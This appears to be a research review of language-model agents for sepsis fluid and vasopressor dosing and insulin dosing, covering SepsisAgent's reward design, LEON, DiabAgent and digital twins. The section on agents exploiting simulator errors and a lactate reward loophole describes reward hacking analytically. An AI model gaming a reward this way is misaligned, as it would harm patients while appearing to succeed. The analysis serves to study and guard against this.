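Training helped a small language model follow sepsis guidelines and avoid extreme doses, at least on old hospital records. There is much less evidence that it taught the model how an individual patient responds to a dose. Wu and colleagues trained SepsisAgent from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, in three stages, and only the last took place inside their simulator, the Clinical World Model.

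### Three stages

In the first stage, the model was trained on about 100,000 worked examples, each containing a patient's measurements, an analysis and a choice of fluid and vasopressor levels. The analysis included predictions of whether the patient would die in hospital and whether they would need a vasopressor within 24 hours. Both prediction tasks come from *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025), a benchmark built from 35,239 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the examples. It was shown which treatment the doctors had chosen and had to argue for that treatment without revealing that it had seen their choice.

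The second stage used only about 1,000 examples, also written by GPT-4.1, to show the model how to consult the simulator over several rounds. Each example had to end with the treatment the doctors actually gave, whatever the simulator had forecast. If the forecasts favored a medium amount of fluid but the doctors had given a low amount, the example still had to explain why low was right. The examples therefore trained the model to consult the simulator, but not necessarily to change its treatment choice because of a forecast.

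The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 3,000 simulated courses of treatment. The agent prescribed, the simulator returned the patient's next state, and this continued to the end of the course. The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model treat the same patient several times and compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

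Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Suppose four attempts earn 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The average is 0.75, so the model learns to repeat its choices from the first three and avoid those from the fourth. The calculation doesn't use doctors' decisions, so the model learns only which courses of treatment score well under the simulator and the reward formula.

### What the reward encourages

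The reward for a course of treatment is

reward = outcome + sum over steps of (SOFA terms + lactate term) − penalties

| Term | Points | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | +15 or −15 | Keeping the patient alive |
| Change in SOFA score | −0.125 × change | Reversing organ failure |
| SOFA score unchanged and above zero | −0.025 | Not leaving a sick patient as they are |
| Change in lactate | −2 × tanh(change) | Bringing lactate down |
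| Guideline violation | −10 | Obeying the rules |
| Endless simulator queries without a decision | −5 | Committing to a treatment |

The tanh function is close to its input for small changes and levels off at ±1 for large ones, so the lactate term can't add or subtract more than 2 points in one step. Wu and colleagues multiply the total by 0.1 and limit it to between −2 and 2.

These numbers make lactate count far more than organ function in the reward at each step. In the published sample run, lactate fell from 2.6 to 1.8 in the first four hours, which added 2 × tanh(0.8), or about 1.33, to the reward. By the second day, the patient's creatinine had risen from 1.1 to 1.6. That rise adds one point to the standard SOFA score, which lowers the reward by 0.125, less than a tenth of what the drop in lactate added. The agent's questionable decision to keep giving very large amounts of fluid is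 consistent with these incentives, but one run can't show that they caused it.

The guideline penalty is also large. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, and a violation subtracts 10. If we ignore the smaller terms and the limit on the total, breaking a rule increases the expected reward only if it raises the patient's chance of survival by more than 10/30, or 33 percentage points. A single choice of fluid level will almost never do that, so the reward favors obeying a rule even when the rule is wrong for this patient.

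### Gains at each stage

The table shows the results after each stage, on the same 725 test episodes as before. Unsafe choices are extreme underdoses and overdoses combined. The last two columns give AUCs as percentages.

| | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Adherence (%) | Unsafe choices (%) | Vasopressor need (AUC) | Death in hospital (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.00 | 2.75 | 70.62 | 65.27 |
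| After stage one | 9.21 | 7.17 | 19.56 | 88.01 | 1.09 | 76.40 | 67.50 |
| After stage two | 8.99 | 6.81 | 19.61 | 96.89 | 0.51 | 74.56 | 67.55 |
| After stage three | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 97.95 | 0.22 | 79.96 | 68.52 |

Most of the improvement in safety came before the agent did any reinforcement learning. Guideline adherence rose by 20 percentage points overall, 19 of them in the first two stages. Unsafe choices fell from about 230 of roughly 8,400 decisions to about 18, and the last stage, reinforcement learning, accounted for only about 24 of the 212 avoided. The clinicians made about 45 unsafe choices.

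The estimates of patient benefit follow a different pattern. *SepsisAgent-4B*, the web page for downloading the model, calls reinforcement learning "the main driver of policy-value improvement". That is true of WIS and WPDIS, which barely rose, or fell, until reinforcement learning, the last stage. But the first stage raised the doubly robust (DR) score by 1.42 points, more than the 1.02 added by reinforcement learning. All three scores have the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. Taken at face value, a DR score of 10.01 would mean that the agent halves the death rate, which is hard to believe.

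WD3QNE, a conventional reinforcement-learning program, scored higher than SepsisAgent on the WIS estimate (12.07 against 11.14), but it followed the guidelines only 88% of the time.

No comparison isolates the effect of training. SepsisAgent had the simulator and the guideline notes, while the untrained Qwen3-4B apparently had neither. Giving both to GPT-4.1-mini raised its adherence from 81% to 94% without training. The same might have happened with Qwen3-4B, in which case much of the gain in adherence came from a few lines in the prompt. The jump after stage two, which used only 1,000 examples, could be partly due to such a change in the prompt.

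The best available comparison for SepsisAgent is o3, which had both aids but no special training. SepsisAgent was slightly ahead on all six measures, with a DR score of 10.01 against o3's 9.46 and unsafe choices in 0.22% of decisions against 0.33%. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell whether these small leads are real. Still, matching o3 with a much smaller model is useful because a hospital could run a model of this size on its own computers. SepsisAgent takes about six seconds per decision.

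High adherence and few extreme doses are also weak evidence that the agent can predict a patient's response, since a fixed rule based on MAP would do well on both measures. The reward did not include the rules for unsafe doses, but those rules broadly agree with the guidelines.

### Did the model absorb patient dynamics?

Wu and colleagues argue that the agent "internalizes" how patients change over time. As evidence, they report that it became better at predicting death and vasopressor need even with the simulator switched off. The AUC for vasopressor need rose from 70.62 to 79.96.

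But in the first stage, before it used the simulator, the model was trained on labeled examples of exactly these two predictions. That stage alone raised the vasopressor AUC by 5.8 points. The second stage then lowered it by 1.8 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by 5.4. The final model is 3.6 points better than the model after stage one, and this smaller figure is the better estimate of what training with the simulator added. For death in hospital, the corresponding gain is one point.

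A gain of 3.6 points is somewhat encouraging because the reward in the last stage did not directly score these predictions. The model may have learned from simulated patients which combinations of measurements tend to come before a collapse in blood pressure. Alternatively, the last stage may have undone some damage from the second stage and made the model state its existing knowledge more consistently. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

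Even a real improvement here would be in forecasting under usual care, and a model can get better at that by learning when doctors in Boston tend to start the drug. Showing that the model had learned drug responses would require it to predict the same patient's MAP on two different doses without help. Wu and colleagues report no such test, though they could have compared the model's predictions with the simulator's to see at least whether it had learned the simulator.

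The remaining gap is also evidence against the stronger claim. The simulator, a small network, predicts death within 90 days with an AUC of 80.4, while the trained language model predicts death in hospital with an AUC of 68.5. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the outcomes differ and the simulator uses 48 hours of data. But a language model that had learned most of the information in the simulator should probably score closer to it.

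### Do better simulators train better agents?

Wu and colleagues also trained the agent in three other simulators with different network designs. The main results come from the two-layer GRU, a simple recurrent network, which had the largest forecasting error of the four.

| Simulator | Forecast error | AUC for death within 90 days | Agent's DR | Agent's WIS | Agent's WPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
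| Transformer | 0.292 | 0.821 | 12.06 | 12.10 | 22.10 |
| LSTM | 0.299 | 0.805 | 9.87 | 10.62 | 23.50 |
| Eight-layer GRU | 0.308 | 0.810 | 10.13 | 11.99 | 22.95 |
| Two-layer GRU | 0.316 | 0.804 | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

The transformer, the design that language models use, had the smallest forecasting error. The agent trained in it had the highest DR and WIS scores but the lowest WPDIS. The LSTM, another recurrent network, had the second-smallest error, but its agent came last on DR and WIS. Wu and colleagues see a tendency for more accurate simulators to produce better agents. They compared four simulators without repeating the training runs, and the evidence for this tendency comes almost entirely from the transformer.

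A weak connection would not be surprising, because reinforcement learning depends on accuracy at both the usual doses and others. Lee and colleagues tested glucose forecasters and found that accuracy at the usual doses was a poor guide to accuracy at other doses.

### Testing in the same hospital

The agent's training records, its simulator and its main test all come from MIMIC-IV. Wu and colleagues set the test records aside during training, which guards against memorizing particular patients but not against errors that affect the whole database. Suppose that doctors give less fluid to patients who look frail and don't record the frailty. The simulator may then wrongly learn that more fluid improves survival. The test records contain the same pattern, so an agent that exploits it can also score well on the test. The fitted model used to compute the DR score can make the same mistake.

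A test in a different hospital could expose such errors if the doctors there had different habits. Wu and colleagues call their test on MIMIC-III "out-of-distribution", but those records come from the same Boston hospital.

| | DR | WIS | WPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SepsisAgent | 10.08 | 11.50 | 16.22 |
| WD3QNE | 6.40 | 9.16 | 18.67 |
| DDQN | 7.03 | 6.03 | 14.56 |
| AI Clinician | 9.91 | 6.39 | 14.25 |
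| Clinicians | 5.90 | 5.77 | 14.92 |

The databases also overlap in time. MIMIC-III covers admissions from 2001 to 2012, and the version of MIMIC-IV in this study covers 2008 to 2019. A patient treated in 2010 could therefore appear in both the training data and the test data, which was supposed to contain new patients. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they removed such patients. Using only MIMIC-III admissions from before 2008 would have avoided most of the problem.

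SepsisAgent had the highest WIS and DR scores, though its DR score was only 0.17 above the AI Clinician's. The results suggest that the agent can handle an older database that records some variables differently. They don't show that training in the simulator was the reason, because the test included no untrained language model. They also provide little evidence about how the agent would perform in hospitals that treat sepsis differently.

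### How an agent can exploit a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the simulator rewards, including its mistakes. For each treatment,

predicted benefit = true benefit + simulator's error

An agent that maximizes the left side will favor both treatments that work and treatments whose benefit the simulator overestimates. In an invented example, a common treatment saves 70% of patients, and the simulator correctly predicts 70%. A rare treatment saves 55%, but the simulator has data on few cases and predicts 80%. Training will move the agent from the common treatment to the rare one, which raises survival in the simulator from 70% to 80% but would lower real survival to 55%.

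Averaging many runs reduces random noise but not this error. Longer training doesn't help either, because it gives the agent more chances to find such errors.

The sepsis agent chooses among 25 treatments at each of 12 steps, which gives 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible two-day courses. The simulator learned from about 14,000 stays. The simulated patient can also reach states that no real patient has been in, such as the negative liver enzyme level in the sample run, and training continues from there.

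Patients on high vasopressor doses die more often because they are sicker. This confounding by indication could lead the part of the simulator that predicts death to associate low doses with survival. An agent could then improve simulated survival by withholding the drug. The guideline penalty discourages this when MAP is below 65 but has less effect above that level.

The reward formula also has a loophole, because it caps the penalty for a large rise in lactate. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, the agent loses 2 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the agent gains 4 × 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 6.1 points. Lactate is back where it started, but the agent is about 4 points ahead. The penalties for death and guideline violations make this loophole hard to exploit, and there is no sign that SepsisAgent learned to do so.

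Wu and colleagues could have checked whether an agent was exploiting flaws in its simulator by training it in one of their four simulators and testing it in the other three. A large drop in reward would suggest that the agent had relied on peculiarities of the simulator it was trained in. A small drop would be only partly reassuring, because the agent could still be exploiting an error that all four simulators had learned from the records.

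### Moving to unfamiliar patients

Researchers can use diabetes simulators to measure how a program trained on one patient performs on others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained conventional programs, not language models, to recommend insulin and meals in a simulator that builds on the UVA/Padova equations. They used eight training methods designed to respect safety limits, and trained a separate program for each combination of three age groups and three treatment settings. Each program practiced on one virtual patient and then treated nine others for a simulated week.

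Seven of the eight methods did well on the training patient, keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83–89% of the time. On the new patients, this fell to 74–78%. Each method lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. None of the seven met the researchers' safety standard of more than 80% on the new patients, though all had met it on the training patient. The eighth method did poorly on both the training patient and the new ones, at 37% and 39%.

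This is good evidence that safe behavior in training doesn't guarantee safe behavior with new patients, but the size of the drop should be interpreted with some caution. One patient is an extremely small training set, and SepsisAgent learned from far more varied data. The nine new patients may also have been harder to treat, and Kwon and colleagues did not train programs on them to see how well they could be treated.

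In another respect, the test was easier than a move from a sepsis simulator to a hospital. The new virtual patients followed the same kind of equations as the old one, with different constants for quantities such as insulin sensitivity. Real sepsis patients would differ from the simulated ones both in their constants and in ways the simulator doesn't represent.

Kwon and colleagues reduced the problem with a "shield" that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. A separate forecaster fits a mixture of learned response patterns to the patient's recent data, then predicts glucose for the program's most likely choices. If a choice is predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high, the shield makes the program less likely to pick it. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield gives carbohydrate and blocks insulin without using the forecaster.

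The gap between 80 and the clinical limit of 70 allows for forecasting errors. For example, if the forecaster overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most 5% of cases, an approved choice keeps glucose above 70 at least 95% of the time. This holds only if the forecaster is that reliable for any dose the program might propose, including unusual ones, where learned forecasters tend to be weakest.

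In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield increased time in range for all eight methods, by 2 to 14 percentage points. In type 1 diabetes, it helped six methods and made almost no difference to the other two. Without a pump, time in range rose for every method, but glucose swung more widely under three of them. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield, because its large insulin corrections pushed glucose so low that the patient needed extra food.

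A forecaster can therefore be useful for vetoing an agent's decisions as well as for training the agent. However, the shield can only choose among treatments that the program already considers. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress can invalidate the forecast, and they tested the shield only on simulated patients.

### LEON: constraining the search instead

LEON uses GPT-4o-mini, without training it further, to search for a treatment for one patient at a time (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, presented at ICLR 2026). The method discourages the model from choosing treatments for which predictions may be unreliable. The model first gathers background from textbooks, medical databases and a specialized medical model. It then proposes 32 treatments, receives a score for each,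 reviews the results and proposes 32 more, up to 2,048 in total.

The score combines the simulator's prediction with two safeguards:

score = μ × (predicted outcome + λ × familiarity)

A second network, the "source critic", measures familiarity by learning to distinguish treatments in past records from the model's proposals. When the proposals as a group stray too far from the records, LEON raises λ, so familiarity counts for more. In an invented example, treatment A has a predicted benefit of 30 months and a familiarity of 0, while B has 36 months and −5. B scores higher when λ = 1 (31 to 30), but A scores higher when λ = 2 (30 to 26).

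The factor μ reflects how consistently the model proposes similar treatments that also score well. If its proposals are scattered, μ is small and the whole batch scores lower. This assumes that a model with relevant medical knowledge will repeatedly propose similar treatments. Consistency is an imperfect guide, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Yao and colleagues also found that LEON is sensitive to the quality of the background information.

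The researchers tested LEON on 100 patients for each of five tasks and compared it with eight other search methods. They also scored the treatment each patient had actually received and the most common or average treatment in the records. The cancer results give the number of months until the next treatment or death.

| Task | LEON | Best other search method | Most common or average treatment | Treatment received |
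|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dose (error in mg/week, lower is better) | 1.36 | 1.36 | 3.46 | 2.68 |
| HIV drugs (viral load, lower is better) | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Breast cancer (months, higher is better) | 72.4 | 69.9 | 26.0 | 29.7 |
| Lung cancer (months, higher is better) | 32.7 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Adverse drug reactions (prediction loss, lower is better) | 12.4 | 20.0 | 1.4 | – |

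LEON had the best average rank, 1.2, and its clearest success was on lung cancer. Its leads on HIV and breast cancer were within the margin of error, and it tied with a standard statistical search method on warfarin, the one task that involves choosing a dose. On adverse reactions, always giving the most common answer did far better than LEON, because one outcome was much more common than the rest.

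Two other methods, OPRO and Eureka, also had GPT-4o-mini propose treatments and learn from the treatments' scores, but without LEON's constraints. LEON beat both on every task. Some of that advantage may come from LEON's medical background material rather than its constraints.

Unlike the sepsis study, this evaluation used separate models to guide the search and to judge the result. Yao and colleagues trained the two on different groups of patients, so a treatment that exploits an error in the first model will not necessarily score well on the second. But the second model is also learned from records, and the breast-cancer results suggest that it scores treatments too highly. Every search method reached at least 49 months before the next treatment or death, against 30 for the treatments patients received. Rearranging existing drugs is very unlikely to produce that much delay.

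LEON's familiarity check, the source critic, also uses only the treatment as input, not the patient's condition. This protects the privacy of the people in the records, but it means that a treatment can pass because it is common in other kinds of patients. In sepsis, a very high vasopressor dose would count as familiar even for someone whose MAP is already 90. LEON also chooses a treatment only once, so it would need further work before it could adjust a drug every four hours.

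## Can a model learn the patient from repeated feedback instead?

A language model can get better at treating a simulated patient by giving a drug, watching the result and keeping notes, although the evidence comes mainly from one small diabetes experiment. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on dosing insulin for virtual people with type 1 diabetes. The best model controlled glucose slightly better than a rule-based program that made decisions four times as often. In a separate week-long test, its results improved when it could keep notes from one day to the next.

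In this study, the simulator takes the place of the patient. Unlike SepsisAgent, the models can't consult it before choosing a dose, so they can't rely too heavily on a tool's forecast. The model gives a single dose and then receives the next glucose readings, which show the dose's effect. But a real patient would suffer the effects of every mistake the model learned from.

### How the loop works

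Each virtual person wears an insulin pump and a sensor that reports glucose every five minutes. The pump delivers insulin continuously at a background rate, called the basal rate, and in larger single doses, called boluses. Once an hour, the model receives the recent glucose values, the pump's records, an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, and its own notes on the person. It predicts where glucose is heading, outputs its reasoning and takes one action. It can give a bolus, temporarily change the basal rate, request a fingerstick blood test to check the sensor, replace the infusion set that carries insulin under the skin, give fast-acting carbohydrate, or wait. Events such as alarms can trigger up to six extra decisions a day.

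Li and colleagues based their simulator, DiabetSim, on published equations for glucose and insulin that include the effects of exercise. Its virtual people differ in body mass and insulin sensitivity, and each person's sensitivity changes from day to day. Their prescribed pump settings may not match the insulin they need, so a model has something to learn about each person.

The test has 32 scenarios. In one, a person takes insulin for a meal and then cancels the meal. Each scenario runs with four to eight people, for a total of 212 three-day tasks. In the main test, nobody tells the model when the person eats, exercises or falls ill.

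The score for each task is

score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × low-glucose score + 0.15 × stability score

Time in range is the percentage of time that true glucose is between 4 and 8 mmol/L (72–144 mg/dL). The low-glucose score is 100 if glucose never drops below 70 mg/dL and falls to zero if glucose is below 70 mg/dL for 15% of the time. The stability score falls as glucose varies more.

This formula penalizes high glucose only lightly. A person whose glucose stayed at a dangerous 300 mg/dL for three days would score 50, because they would have no lows and perfect stability, so a score near 50 can mean very poor control.

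### A narrow lead over OpenAPS

The main comparison is with OpenAPS, an open-source program that people with diabetes use to automate their pumps. The other two programs in the table follow simpler dosing rules.

| | Decides every | Score | Time in range (%) | Low-glucose score | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
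| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |
| Standard dosing with extra rules | 15 min | 63.6 | 38.4 | 95.0 | 74.2 |
| Standard dosing | 15 min | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 | 74.4 |

Claude's lead over OpenAPS comes mostly from time in range, which was about 43 minutes a day longer with Claude. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it's hard to say how much of the lead is due to chance. The two standard dosing programs are weak baselines here because they can give a meal bolus only when someone reports a meal, and nobody did.

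When OpenAPS also made decisions only once an hour, it scored 63.2, lower than all five language models. But OpenAPS needs little computation, so it can run more often than that. Shortening its interval from 30 to 15 minutes raised its score by 2.8 points, more than Claude's lead. The sensor reports every five minutes, so OpenAPS might have caught up with Claude if it had made decisions more often.

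Claude could also request fingersticks and give carbohydrate, while OpenAPS only adjusts insulin. Some of Claude's advantage may come from these extra actions. In real life, the person wearing the pump would do some of them.

### Is the scoring range fair?

The benchmark's glucose range is narrower than the one doctors usually use. *Time in Tight Range for Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Scheinker and Maahs, 2025) gives the usual goal as more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and describes a proposed alternative of more than 50% of the time between 70 and 140 mg/dL. The range in the proposed alternative is close to the one Li and colleagues chose.

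The narrow range could put OpenAPS at a disadvantage because the language models' prompt includes the scoring range and an instruction to aim for 5–6 mmol/L when that is safe. OpenAPS instead aims for the target in its settings, which Li and colleagues do not report. If that target were 130 mg/dL (an invented figure), glucose starting at the target would leave the scoring range after rising by 14 mg/dL or falling by 58 mg/dL.

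With typical settings, the disadvantage would be smaller. The sample on OpenAPS's documentation page *settings/bg_targets.json* sets a target of 100–120 mg/dL, near the middle of the scoring range. Users can also change the target, and AAPS, an Android app that runs the same algorithm, accepts a lower target limit of 80 mg/dL. A fairer test would give OpenAPS and the models the same target and report results for both ranges. Readings between 144 and 180 mg/dL would count as good on the wider range, which could shrink or reverse a lead as small as Claude's.

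Time in range also depends heavily on the task. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, OpenAPS kept a virtual person from the UVA/Padova simulator in range 87.2% of the time after a single meal, and it was given the meal's carbohydrate content. That figure is not very comparable to the 51.6% in the table.

### Do the notes help?

To test whether Claude learned about each person, Li and colleagues simulated six people for a week under four conditions. In all four, Claude started a new conversation each day and its weights never changed, so it could carry lessons forward only in its notes. In the daily review, it looked at how the person had responded to treatment and wrote a plan for the following days.

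| | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 | Whole week | Time in range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes erased each day | 72.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 43.3 |
| Notes kept | 73.1 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 49.4 |
| Notes and daily review | 72.7 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 78.7 | 58.0 |
| Notes, review and feedback on earlier plans | 74.3 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.6 |

The best evidence of learning is that Claude's lead grew over time. With notes and a daily review, Claude scored 0.1 points higher than the version without notes on the first day, 7.5 higher on the fourth and 11.7 higher on the seventh. If the review had only made Claude more careful, we would expect the lead to appear on the second day and then stay about the same.

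The experiment had only one run per person in each condition. Even without notes, the daily average moved between 66.9 and 76.3, so the 3.3 points gained over the week from notes alone could be partly chance. Li and colleagues also write that "historical runs" used an earlier prompt, but do not say which runs those were. If they were all in one condition, the prompt could explain some of the difference between conditions.

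It's also unclear what Claude learned. In the three cases that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the same problem recurred at about the same time each day. A note that glucose tends to fall in the late morning would help in such cases, even if Claude had learned nothing about how strongly the person responds to insulin. Real people have routines too, so such notes are useful, but they would help less with someone whose days vary more.

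The week-long test measures how well Claude controls glucose, not how well it predicts the effect of a dose. To test prediction, researchers could ask Claude on day one and again on day seven to predict the effect of an extra unit of insulin, then compare both answers with the result in DiabetSim. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

Learning from feedback doesn't require a language model. AAPS can re-estimate a person's insulin sensitivity from the last 8 to 24 hours of data, and a related program uses weeks of records to tune the pump's settings. The OpenAPS baseline had only an approximate version of this adjustment, so the comparison may understate what a conventional controller can learn.

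### A biased sensor and a leaking pump

In one of its clearest successes, Claude treated dangerously low glucose in a nine-year-old girl whose sensor was reading far too high. She had received insulin for breakfast, skipped the meal and then exercised. Ten hours into the task, the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL, which looks normal, but a fingerstick showed 50. Claude gave her 12 g of fast carbohydrate.

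The next morning, Claude recalled the sensor's error and requested another fingerstick, which showed 51 when the sensor read about 91. After 15 g of carbohydrate, her glucose rose to 86 in 15 minutes. On the third morning, Claude cut the basal rate to 20% for two hours before the expected drop in glucose, citing the lows on the previous two days.

She still had some lows, but her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about two and a half hours over the three days (3.5% of the time), compared with about eight hours (11%) under OpenAPS. Claude scored 72.8 and OpenAPS 48.5. The notes were useful because a fingerstick had shown which explanation was right. Without the fingerstick, Claude would have had little reason to doubt a reading of 94.

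Claude did much worse with a teenage girl whose pump leaked at the point where insulin enters the body. Only 15% of each dose reached her body, and her sensor also drifted. Her high glucose could have meant unreported food, a greater need for insulin or a leak, and Claude repeatedly blamed food or changing insulin needs. It replaced the infusion set almost 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery returned to normal.

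The leak came back on the second and third days, but Claude never replaced the set again. It kept giving more insulin, 59 boluses in total over the three days. At 50 hours, with the sensor at the top of its scale, it gave another 2.5 units. If the leak was as bad as the first time, less than 0.4 units reached her. She spent 10.7% of the time in range under Claude and 44.6% under OpenAPS. Claude scored 47.4 and OpenAPS scored 66.2.

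Claude had found the right explanation once but did not test it again when the same symptoms returned. Replacing the infusion set is a good test, because if glucose then falls after an ordinary dose, the old set was probably leaking. Another bolus is a poor test and can be dangerous. As *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* explains, rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours, so repeated doses can add up and cause a severe low. The 59 boluses could have done so if the real cause had been a sensor reading too high.

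The girl had no lows, so she got full marks on that part of the score. But the score does not measure ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood that can develop when a person with type 1 diabetes gets too little insulin for too long. Li and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either kind of behavior occurs.

### Telling the model more

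Information from the patient can be worth more than extra decisions. Li and colleagues tested this in two scenarios, each with one 39-year-old man. These are Claude's scores when it made hourly decisions:

| | Device data only | Plus meal times and carbohydrate | Plus written reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pump | 55.2 | 60.1 | 98.4 |
| Exercise | 82.1 | 96.3 | 97.9 |

The total gains were 43.2 points for the leak and 15.7 for exercise. With only device data, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added just 10.5 and 3.7 points, respectively. Each score comes from a single three-day run, but the 43-point gain is too large to be mostly noise.

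Almost all of the gain in the exercise case came from meal reports, which OpenAPS can also use. In the leak case, the gain came almost entirely from written reports, which only the language model can read. Those reports can describe upcoming events, so the man may in effect have told Claude about the leak, which a real patient often wouldn't know about.

### Pairing a slow model with a fast controller

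When a language model makes decisions an hour apart, a rule-based program can make adjustments in between. Li and colleagues tried this in three cases. A background controller adjusted the basal rate after each new sensor reading, while Claude kept its usual schedule and chose boluses, carbohydrate and device actions.

| | Slowly absorbed meals | Recovery from stress | Eating again after illness |
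|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 71.8 | 79.1 | 67.7 |
| Claude alone | 80.6 | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| Both | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.5 |

The pair beat the controller alone in all three cases and Claude alone in two, but there was only one run of each. The controller alone was weaker than the OpenAPS baseline in the main test because it changed only the basal rate, while OpenAPS could also give small boluses.

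This arrangement improves control but doesn't check Claude's decisions. When Claude sets a temporary basal rate, that rate overrides the controller until it expires or Claude cancels it. If Claude wrongly sets the rate to 20% for two hours, the controller can't raise it as glucose climbs.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) applies the rules after the model instead. A language model learned to imitate an insulin-dosing program trained by reinforcement learning, and fixed safety rules check every dose before it reaches the pump. In simulation, this system had fewer catastrophic failures than the original program. The safety rules may explain much of the improvement if the original program ran without them.

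The model could instead change the controller's settings and never order a dose itself. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems in engineering, describes a model that sets parameters for a fast controller, which uses them until the model's next decision. For example, the model could read "football practice at four" and raise the glucose target, while the controller calculated each dose. A wrong setting would still last until the next decision. The model's data are also out of date by the time it answers, which matters more for blood pressure than for glucose.

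### Digital twins that keep updating

A digital twin is a simulator of one patient that researchers update as new data arrive, usually by re-estimating the constants in its equations or retraining a network. *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) avoids retraining by putting the new information in a language model's prompt. The prompt contains the patient's recent history, descriptions of the drugs, and records of a few similar patients who had the same treatments. The model predicts the patient's next state, and the program can choose new patient records as the simulation continues.

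They tested it on three years of registry data from people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Its average error was 4.63, compared with 5.84 for assuming no change and 5.44 for the best other digital twin. Results on simulated lung-cancer patients were mixed, and that other twin had a smaller average error (3.42, compared with 4.28).

Another test involved ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug approved in 2012. When the prompt only named the drug, the model's average error for patients who took it was 4.95. Adding a short description of the drug's effects reduced the error to 4.75, and adding the first year of data from other patients reduced it to 4.28. The model can therefore use new information about a drug without retraining. But it learned about the drug mostly from other patients' data, since the registry adds only one set of measurements per patient each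 year.

Other programs store lessons from one patient's past, as Claude's notes do. In *LLM-as-RNN* (2026), a language model predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, sees the correct ones and rewrites its memory. In one example, it missed low potassium in a woman with leukemia and added a reminder to its memory to watch for electrolyte problems in patients with blood diseases. The advice is sensible, but the model drew a rule about a group of patients from one miss.

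A false lesson can do lasting harm. If Claude had written "eats without reporting it" about the girl with the leaking pump, the note would have supported the wrong treatment for days. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) uses a small separate model to select which lessons an agent stores. Over 90 simulated days with 20 users, this agent did better than an agent without memory and three agents with other kinds of memory. But a false lesson is still hard to filter out when it fits all the available readings.

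Some researchers leave the learning to conventional methods. In *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025), a language model interprets what simulated participants in an exercise program write about how they feel, while a standard algorithm learns from their responses. *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate a person's constants directly from meals, insulin and glucose, which is much faster than fitting them from scratch. In *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026), other parts of the system adapt to recent data and choose the treatment, while the language model only explains the choice.

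The feedback also has to come from the patient. *From Prediction to Intervention* (Huang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that revises a meal, checks the expected rise in glucose with a predictor fitted to that person, and revises again. On one dataset, this lowered the predicted measure of glucose rise from 170 to 143. But nobody ate the revised meals, so the process could not correct errors in the predictor.

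Evidence from real people is scarce, and the best of it doesn't involve language models. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a six-month randomized trial in which people with automated insulin pumps had their settings adjusted every two weeks using personal digital twins. Their time in range and long-term glucose improved. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* describes a much smaller trial in which ten people with type 2 diabetes received daily advice on diet and exercise, not drug doses, from a twin that the researchers retrained each week. Nine others did not receive this advice. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) cites a review of eight digital-twin systems for type 1 diabetes, which described the lack of real-world validation as one of the biggest barriers to their use.

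### Which drugs allow learning by trial?

Glucose control is close to an ideal case for learning from feedback. A sensor gives 288 readings a day, a dose of rapid-acting insulin shows most of its effect within hours, and eating carbohydrate can usually correct low glucose within minutes. A model can therefore make several small mistakes in a day and learn from each.

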